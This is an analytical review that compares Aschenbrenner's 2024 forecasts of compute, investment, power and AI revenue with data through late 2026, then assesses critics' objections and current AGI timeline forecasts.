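In June 2025 a public audit compared the essay's numbers with the available data. The auditor calculated where each of Aschenbrenner's trends should have been by mid-2025 and looked for the actual figures in company announcements, press reports and Epoch AI's database.

| Measure | On trend for mid-2025 | Auditor's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly AI investment | $300 billion | About $320 billion planned by four companies |
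| AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | 15–20 million | 12–16 million |
| AI power compared with US electricity | 3% | 2.3–2.9% |
| Largest training cluster (H100-equivalents) | 300,000 | 100,000–150,000 |
| Highest AI revenue run rate | $10 billion in early 2025, $20–40 billion by December | $13 billion (Microsoft, January) |

The auditor judged that investment, chips and power were on track, but that revenue and the largest cluster were behind. The training compute of individual models was scattered around the trend. xAI's Grok 3 was about 0.4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) above it, while some OpenAI models were up to 0.5 OOMs below. Overall, the auditor thought the evidence roughly supported growth of half an OOM a year.

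Parts of the audit need correcting. It credits Aschenbrenner with a forecast of half an OOM a year from unhobbling, but his chapter gives no such figure. It also estimates that better algorithms had made training 3.5 to 10 times as efficient since GPT-4, and spreads this gain over 15 months to get 0.4 to 0.8 OOMs a year. But GPT-4 was released in March 2023, 27 months before the audit, so the gain comes to only about 0.25 to 0.45 OOMs a year, which is below his trend. The power figure is also generous, since it includes capacity that companies had ordered but not yet switched on.

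The largest cluster, however, was probably not behind. Epoch AI now estimates that New Carlisle reached 300,000 H100-equivalents on 23 June 2025, almost exactly on trend. But the auditor was looking for chips connected in a single network, and those at New Carlisle may not have been.

### Late 2026

Most of the physical measures have now reached Aschenbrenner's figures for 2026.

| Measure | Projection for 2026 | Outcome |
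|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | 1 million H100-equivalents | 1.475 million at one site |
| Its power | 1 GW | 1.25 GW |
| Largest training run | Nearly 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP (his trend, extended) | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the largest known |
| Yearly AI investment | $500 billion | $720–740 billion at four companies, not all for AI |
| AI chips shipped (H100-equivalents) | Tens of millions | Roughly 33 million, if the trend held |
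| Share of leading-edge chip production | 25% | About 11% in 2025 |
| AI power compared with US electricity | 5% | Roughly 5–7% |
| Highest AI revenue run rate | $100 billion by mid-2026 | About $45 billion in May |

Colossus 2 is the largest operating site. If the count starts in August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training, the trend reaches 1 million H100-equivalents in August 2026. Colossus 2 passed that level in June or July, and Epoch AI put it at 1.475 million in late November. That works out to 0.84 kilowatts of computing hardware per H100-equivalent. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, so Aschenbrenner's 1 kilowatt was a good guess.

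But a data centre is not necessarily one training cluster. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and the chips there may be working on many separate jobs.

This may partly explain why the largest known training run, Grok 4's, is well below the trend. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, or 25 times as much as GPT-4's, while the trend implied about 140 times by the end of 2026. The hardware for a larger run exists. Colossus 2 could have carried out about 3.4 × 10²⁷ operations if it had spent three months on a single model, using the chips it had in June at 40% of their maximum speed. Outsiders have had little data on the leading closed models since early 2025, so a lab may have done a run of this size without announcing it.

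Labs may also have had reasons to hold back. OpenAI's very large GPT-4.5 disappointed many people in 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

Spending has exceeded the projection. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan capital spending of $720 to $740 billion in 2026, according to Fitzgerald (2026) in *Follow the CAPEX*. Chang (2026) notes in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* that this is nearly three times the level of two years earlier. Some of the money goes to things other than AI, but other companies are investing too. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, Epoch AI (2026) expects worldwide AI investment to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year. In October, Microsoft cut its planned spending by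 $5 billion because suppliers delivered capacity late, which fits Aschenbrenner's view that infrastructure is harder to find than money.

Chip shipments are also on course. Epoch AI's estimates imply that chipmakers sold about 13 million H100-equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that yearly additions have been growing about 2.5-fold. This growth has taken a smaller share of leading-edge production than Aschenbrenner expected. In Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, the four largest designers account for about 11% of that production in both 2024 and 2025.

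The electricity figure is the roughest. Epoch AI tracks 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 20.4 GW, and such sites typically draw 60% to 80% of their capacity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the 86 sites it tracked in September covered 44% of the world's AI compute. If the 99 sites cover about half, AI uses 24 to 33 GW worldwide, equivalent to 5% to 7% of average US electricity production (485 GW).

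Revenue is the clearest miss, although the forecast's growth rate has held up surprisingly well. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and had reportedly neared $45 billion by May. OpenAI's was $2 billion in February 2024, and doubling that every six months gives almost exactly the same figure for May 2026. Picking the fastest-growing company after the fact makes the trend look stronger, but Aschenbrenner's milestone was for a company the size of Google or Microsoft, which could add AI to products it already sold to hundreds of millions of people.

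### The next steps up

The sites under construction fall short of the 2028 projection, especially in power. The largest in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which is due to reach 2.3 GW in the second quarter of 2028. The projection is 10 GW. The gap in computing power is smaller. Meta's Hyperion should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents in January 2028, compared with about 5 million on the trend for that date. Newer chips do more work per watt, so Hyperion, including its cooling, should need about half to two-thirds of the power per H100-equivalent that Aschenbrenner allowed. Epoch AI counts only projects already under construction, and a company that breaks ground in early 2027 could still finish a bigger site by the end of 2028.

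The record for computing power at one site has doubled every seven months since 2024, and the record for electrical capacity every ten months. If both trends continue, a single site will reach 100 million H100-equivalents in mid-2030, on Aschenbrenner's schedule, but its computing hardware will need only about 25 GW. It is hard to project that far ahead with much confidence from two years of records.

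His $100 billion cluster for AGI is much closer. Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $86 billion at the roughly $38 million per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Colossus 2 and New Carlisle. A single site of about the size he had in mind should therefore exist around mid-2028, some months after his date for AGI. A lab that could train one model across several sites might have that much computing power sooner. OpenAI's data centres had 1.9 GW in total at the end of 2025, and the company forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts for 2027.

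Beyond 2027, the main obstacle is money. To match Aschenbrenner's second table, AI investment would have to reach $2 trillion in 2028, about 6% of current US GDP, and $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter. Even 6% is well above the yearly average of the British railway boom. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending by the four companies and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They would then need savings, borrowing or new investors to expand further.

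Leading labs can increase their computing power faster than the world's total grows for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI multiplied its computing power by about four in 2025, while the world's total tripled. At the end of that year, the five developers with the most compute probably had less than half of the total, which leaves room for rapid growth through 2027. Once they use most of the world's chips, their computing power can grow only as fast as total supply. Sustaining fourfold annual growth would then require more than doubling investment every year, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI makes the whole economy grow dramatically faster.

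## Does more effective compute lead to AGI?

The leading labs can probably keep getting bigger computers through 2027. For the forecast to come true, they must also use those computers to build a system that can fully do an AI researcher's job. In mid-2024, many of the essay's critics doubted that this would happen. Since then, labs have released reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering, and agents that can work for hours. Some of the 2024 objections have held up much better than others.

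### The school-age scale

Aschenbrenner's last step treats GPT-4 as a smart high-schooler and adds one more jump of the same size. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, Kannegieter (2024) objects that GPT-4's abilities did not match those of a high-schooler. It could write a grocery list in iambic pentameter, which few students can, but it got long sums wrong. Chatbots had also invented cases for a legal brief and suggested thickening pizza sauce with glue, which a student would be unlikely to do. If a model's abilities match no particular age, the next jump has no clear starting point, and nobody can say where it will end.

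Other critics say that the scale leaves out the ability to learn. A child can become a researcher because she notices what she doesn't know and finds ways to learn it. GPT-2 and GPT-4 both stopped learning when their training ended. Successive models could therefore improve from preschool-level to university-level exam results without gaining a child's ability to learn.

Aschenbrenner could reply that the ages are only illustrations, and that what matters is how much each jump improved the models. Exam results support him. In autumn 2025, *Retrospective Book Review*, published in the newsletter AGI Friday, found that models had "absolutely" outpaced many college graduates at homework and exams. They had also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A year later, Stephen Witt of *The New Yorker* listed among the predictions that had come true the one that AI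 would outperform even people with doctorates at intellectual tasks (quoted in Varun, 2026, *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*).

But doing well on exams has not made models able to do a researcher's job. In 2024 Aschenbrenner treated "as smart as PhDs" and "able to do a researcher's work" as roughly the same point on his chart. Models have now arguably reached the first, but he himself does not expect AI to automate even half of one leading lab's research until mid-2027. He correctly predicted that models would keep climbing the scale, but as critics argued, the scale does not measure the distance to AGI.

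### Does unhobbling explain too much?

GPT-4 failed at many things that high-schoolers can do. Aschenbrenner blamed most of these failures on hobbling and said that the raw intelligence was mostly there. Critics answered that this claim cannot be refuted, because he could explain away any failure this way. Kannegieter added that unhobbling requires the intelligence it is supposed to release. A search tool helps only if the model can tell which results to trust, and step-by-step reasoning helps only if it chooses the right steps.

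The claim was hard to test as a description of GPT-4 but easier to test as a forecast, because Aschenbrenner named the limits he expected developers to remove. One was the inability to make good use of more time to think, which reasoning models largely removed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance, followed by a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models. Three of its four measures show an acceleration. The fourth, based on unusual coding problems, does not, possibly because models get only five attempts to submit working code.

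METR's tests of agents show a similar change. METR rates each task by how long it takes a person and tracks the length of the tasks agents can complete. This length originally doubled every seven months. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, it doubled about every three and a half months for more recent models, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The scales of such measures depend on their designers' choices, so a shared flaw could produce a similar change in several of them at once. Progress was also uneven. *Retrospective Book Review* found in 2025 that agents mostly failed at tasks on the open internet.

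Unhobbling turned out to matter more than the essay's arithmetic suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2's base model predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4's, from almost three years earlier. Apart from GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between therefore came from later stages of training and from reasoning.

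Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much these other gains contribute. Ivanov studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Among models whose base versions predicted text equally well, scores still rose about 52% as fast as the best scores among all open reasoning models, with an uncertainty range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds at the leading closed labs, which Ivanov thinks is far from certain, about half of recent progress came from outside pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text.

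*Retrospective Book Review* considers the case where the whole jump came from unhobbling. Aschenbrenner would then be right about the date and about what the resulting systems are like, but his OOM count would not be vindicated, because it covers only base models, which would have contributed little to the jump.

It also matters whether training after pretraining unlocks existing abilities or creates new ones. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) takes a position close to Aschenbrenner's. He thinks other methods are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from pretraining. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes reinforcement learning as the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. If reinforcement learning only unlocks abilities, the gains will end when the base model has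 none left to unlock, but if it teaches new ones, the gains can continue for as long as labs can find suitable practice tasks.

### Reasoning, data and reliability

Kannegieter's boldest claim was that language models "can't reason" and only match patterns in their training data. He had good evidence for this as of 2024. Models that had learned "A is B" often could not work out that B is A. GPT-4 never got more than 10% of sums right when the numbers had five or more digits. On ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles designed to be unlike anything in the training data, the best model scored 43%, against a human average of 84%.

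This claim has not held up. In autumn 2025, *Retrospective Book Review* repeated an example from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in which GPT-5 contributed meaningful mathematical insights to a quantum computing paper, enough to make a person a borderline candidate for co-authorship. A year later, OpenAI reported that one of its models had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). If nobody had found these results before, the model could not have copied them from its training data.

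Kannegieter also made a more modest point, which has held up better. Aschenbrenner had cited the Go program AlphaGo as a precedent for models that learn by practising. Kannegieter replied that every game of Go ends in a clear win or loss, whereas most tasks have no such test. Mathematics does have one, since software can check a proof line by line, so a model can fail hundreds of times and still succeed if one proof passes.

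Much research is harder to score. Even in programming, where automated tests are common, METR found in March 2026 that the people in charge of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. A large part of an AI researcher's job is choosing which experiments to run, and those choices are even harder to check.

Kannegieter also complained that Aschenbrenner mentions hallucinations, in which a model confidently makes things up, only once in 165 pages. A research agent that occasionally makes something up and then builds on it would soon be useless. In his view, being right most of the time would not be enough, since nobody would get into a self-driving car that was only 90% accurate.

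Small error rates compound over long projects. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time and never notices its mistakes has only a 22% chance of completing 50 steps without an error. Real agents can notice and correct mistakes, so the calculation is too pessimistic, but it shows why a model can pass an exam and still need supervision for a week's work.

Kannegieter cited estimates that high-quality public text could run out around 2028, and pointed out that experts never write down much of what they know. In Nautilus, Hossenfelder made a similar argument about "tacit knowledge", adding that a computer can't learn from what isn't there. Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem, because a model that practises on checkable tasks produces its own data. It helps least with judgement that nobody has recorded and no program can score. OpenAI's latest models show no sign of a data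 wall, since their text prediction has recently been improving much faster than before.

### Are the trendlines straight?

Hossenfelder cites three failed forecasts against the rule "Trust the trendline". In 1960 the computer scientist Herbert Simon speculated that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. In the 1970s Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, thought human-level intelligence was a few years away. In 1993 the computer scientist Vernor Vinge predicted that runaway technological progress would begin within 30 years. Hossenfelder concludes that people at the frontier of research vastly overestimate how quickly the world can change.

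Her list contains only failures, and Aschenbrenner's examples are mostly successes, so neither shows how often such forecasts come true. Kannegieter's objection is fairer. He accepts that deep learning has made impressive gains, but says that Aschenbrenner ignores the obstacles it had not yet overcome. Aschenbrenner can reply that he extrapolates quantities that others have measured. That is a good answer for computing power, but getting from those quantities to AGI still requires a judgement about what the machines will be able to do, as Simon's forecast did.

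Algorithmic progress also depends more on growth in computing power than the essay suggests. Aschenbrenner assumes that better algorithms add about 0.5 OOMs a year whatever happens to computing power. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* tested algorithms discovered between 2012 and 2023 and found that they save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. A method might halve the compute needed to train a small model but cut it tenfold for a huge one. Part of the gain that Aschenbrenner credits to algorithms therefore appeared only because labs were also building bigger computers, and such gains would shrink if the build-out slowed.

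Other ways of measuring give very different rates. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, estimates that the training compute needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold each year, or 1.2 to 1.8 OOMs. The estimate is based on models that reached a given test score with less training compute than any before them. It measures how fast others can catch up, which is easier than leading, partly because they can train on a better model's answers. The test scores also include gains that Aschenbrenner would call unhobbling.

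Faster algorithmic progress would not necessarily support Aschenbrenner's forecast. If algorithms had added 1.2 to 1.8 OOMs a year at the frontier, and compute another 0.5, effective compute would have grown by 5 to 7 OOMs in the last three years, so the 5-OOM jump in his forecast would already have happened without producing AGI.

Progress can still look smooth when it comes from many small discoveries. In a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, 82 improvements produced a 33-fold speed-up, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. That is an average of about 4.4% each. The contest supports Aschenbrenner's view that a trend can continue without a known breakthrough to sustain it, although it provides little evidence of how long this can last.

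### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

The largest known departure from a straight line is upward. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki published the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5, measured on company code kept out of training. To calculate this loss, also called log-perplexity, researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, then average the results (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

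The table uses OpenAI's figures as summarised by overfeed.news. The last column converts them back into probabilities.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Average (geometric) probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

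In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these data for METR. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The simple scaling law predicts that if effective compute grows tenfold every year, loss falls by the same percentage each year, so the yearly drop should shrink slightly instead of growing.

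Part of the explanation may be that the earlier period was unusually slow. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of accumulated research at once. This fits the small difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If the model at 0.76 dates from the second half of 2026, the average fall since GPT-4 is roughly 0.04 a year, about twice the earlier rate. The faster rate may not continue if it comes from releasing a backlog of research.

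The measurements could also mislead. The set of test code is small, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. OpenAI also plotted loss against date rather than training compute, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the fall in loss came from bigger computers and how much from better methods. Raschka would like to see a plot against compute.

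The sharp fall in loss also has not produced an equally sharp rise in ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that the ECI and another capability index show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use additional output, such as longer reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss, so forecasting loss is still not enough to forecast AGI.

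### What forecasters expect now

In his investor letter of 24 November 2026, Aschenbrenner estimates that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, with hardware and algorithms each contributing about threefold, according to *“AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. This matches the essay's rate of 1 OOM a year, but instead of extrapolating that rate, he now expects growth to speed up because AI does part of the research.

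*爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026) reports that Aschenbrenner thinks algorithms are already improving two to three times as fast as before, and AI overall 1.5 to 2 times as fast. These figures are consistent if a normal year means 1 OOM, since hardware still adding 0.5 OOMs a year and algorithms now adding 1 to 1.5 would total 1.5 to 2. *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he expects about three years of progress in 2027, with a range of two to six. If hardware stays on trend, three years of progress would require algorithms to add 2.5 OOMs that year, five times their old rate.

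In the letter, Aschenbrenner projects that Anthropic's model Claude will fully automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November. He concedes that he assumed the curve behind these dates rather than fitting it to data. His evidence includes 19 hours of work by AI agents at Anthropic for every hour by a human researcher, and more than 45 times as much code per engineer as in 2024.

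Such figures measure activity, and progress has risen far less. METR estimated from Anthropic's internal data that its models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on well-defined tasks, and attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as strong evidence that full automation of AI research will come sooner than he had thought. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects that Anthropic may simply have made the same improvement in training as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. In a direct test of agents earlier in 2026, METR had six AI models try to improve on the training-speed contest's record from March, and they made only small contributions.

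Other forecasters disagree widely, partly because they are predicting different things. In the table, the forecasts by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher, come from their conversation with Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. The survey of AI researchers is the one Kannegieter cited in August 2024.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
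|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | AI researchers better than people | End of 2027 |
| Aschenbrenner | Superintelligence | 2028 |
| Kokotajlo | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | AI more competent than any human expert | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
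| Erdil | AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store | 2027 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Automation of complex knowledge work such as AI research | 50% by 2060 |
| Surveyed AI researchers | Automation of all labour | 50% in the 2100s |

Aschenbrenner's first forecast, Kokotajlo's first and the survey's date of 2060 come closest to the essay's strict definition of AGI. The survey is the oldest forecast in the table and predates most of the progress since GPT-4. Even so, Kannegieter mentions a concern that its dates may be too early, because researchers who expected rapid progress may have been more likely to answer. Kokotajlo has become more confident. When Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, they considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but their median dates were later.

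Kokotajlo and Erdil mainly disagree about what happens once AI can do AI research. Kokotajlo expects progress to accelerate greatly and remaining weaknesses, such as models' need for large amounts of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil, whose measurements of image classifiers Aschenbrenner used in 2024, doubts that better software alone can cause such an acceleration while the supply of chips stays roughly fixed. He gives it a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. Erdil's view gets some support from the finding that better algorithms save more compute in larger training runs, which suggests that even excellent AI researchers would gain less from new methods if they had to keep using the same computers.
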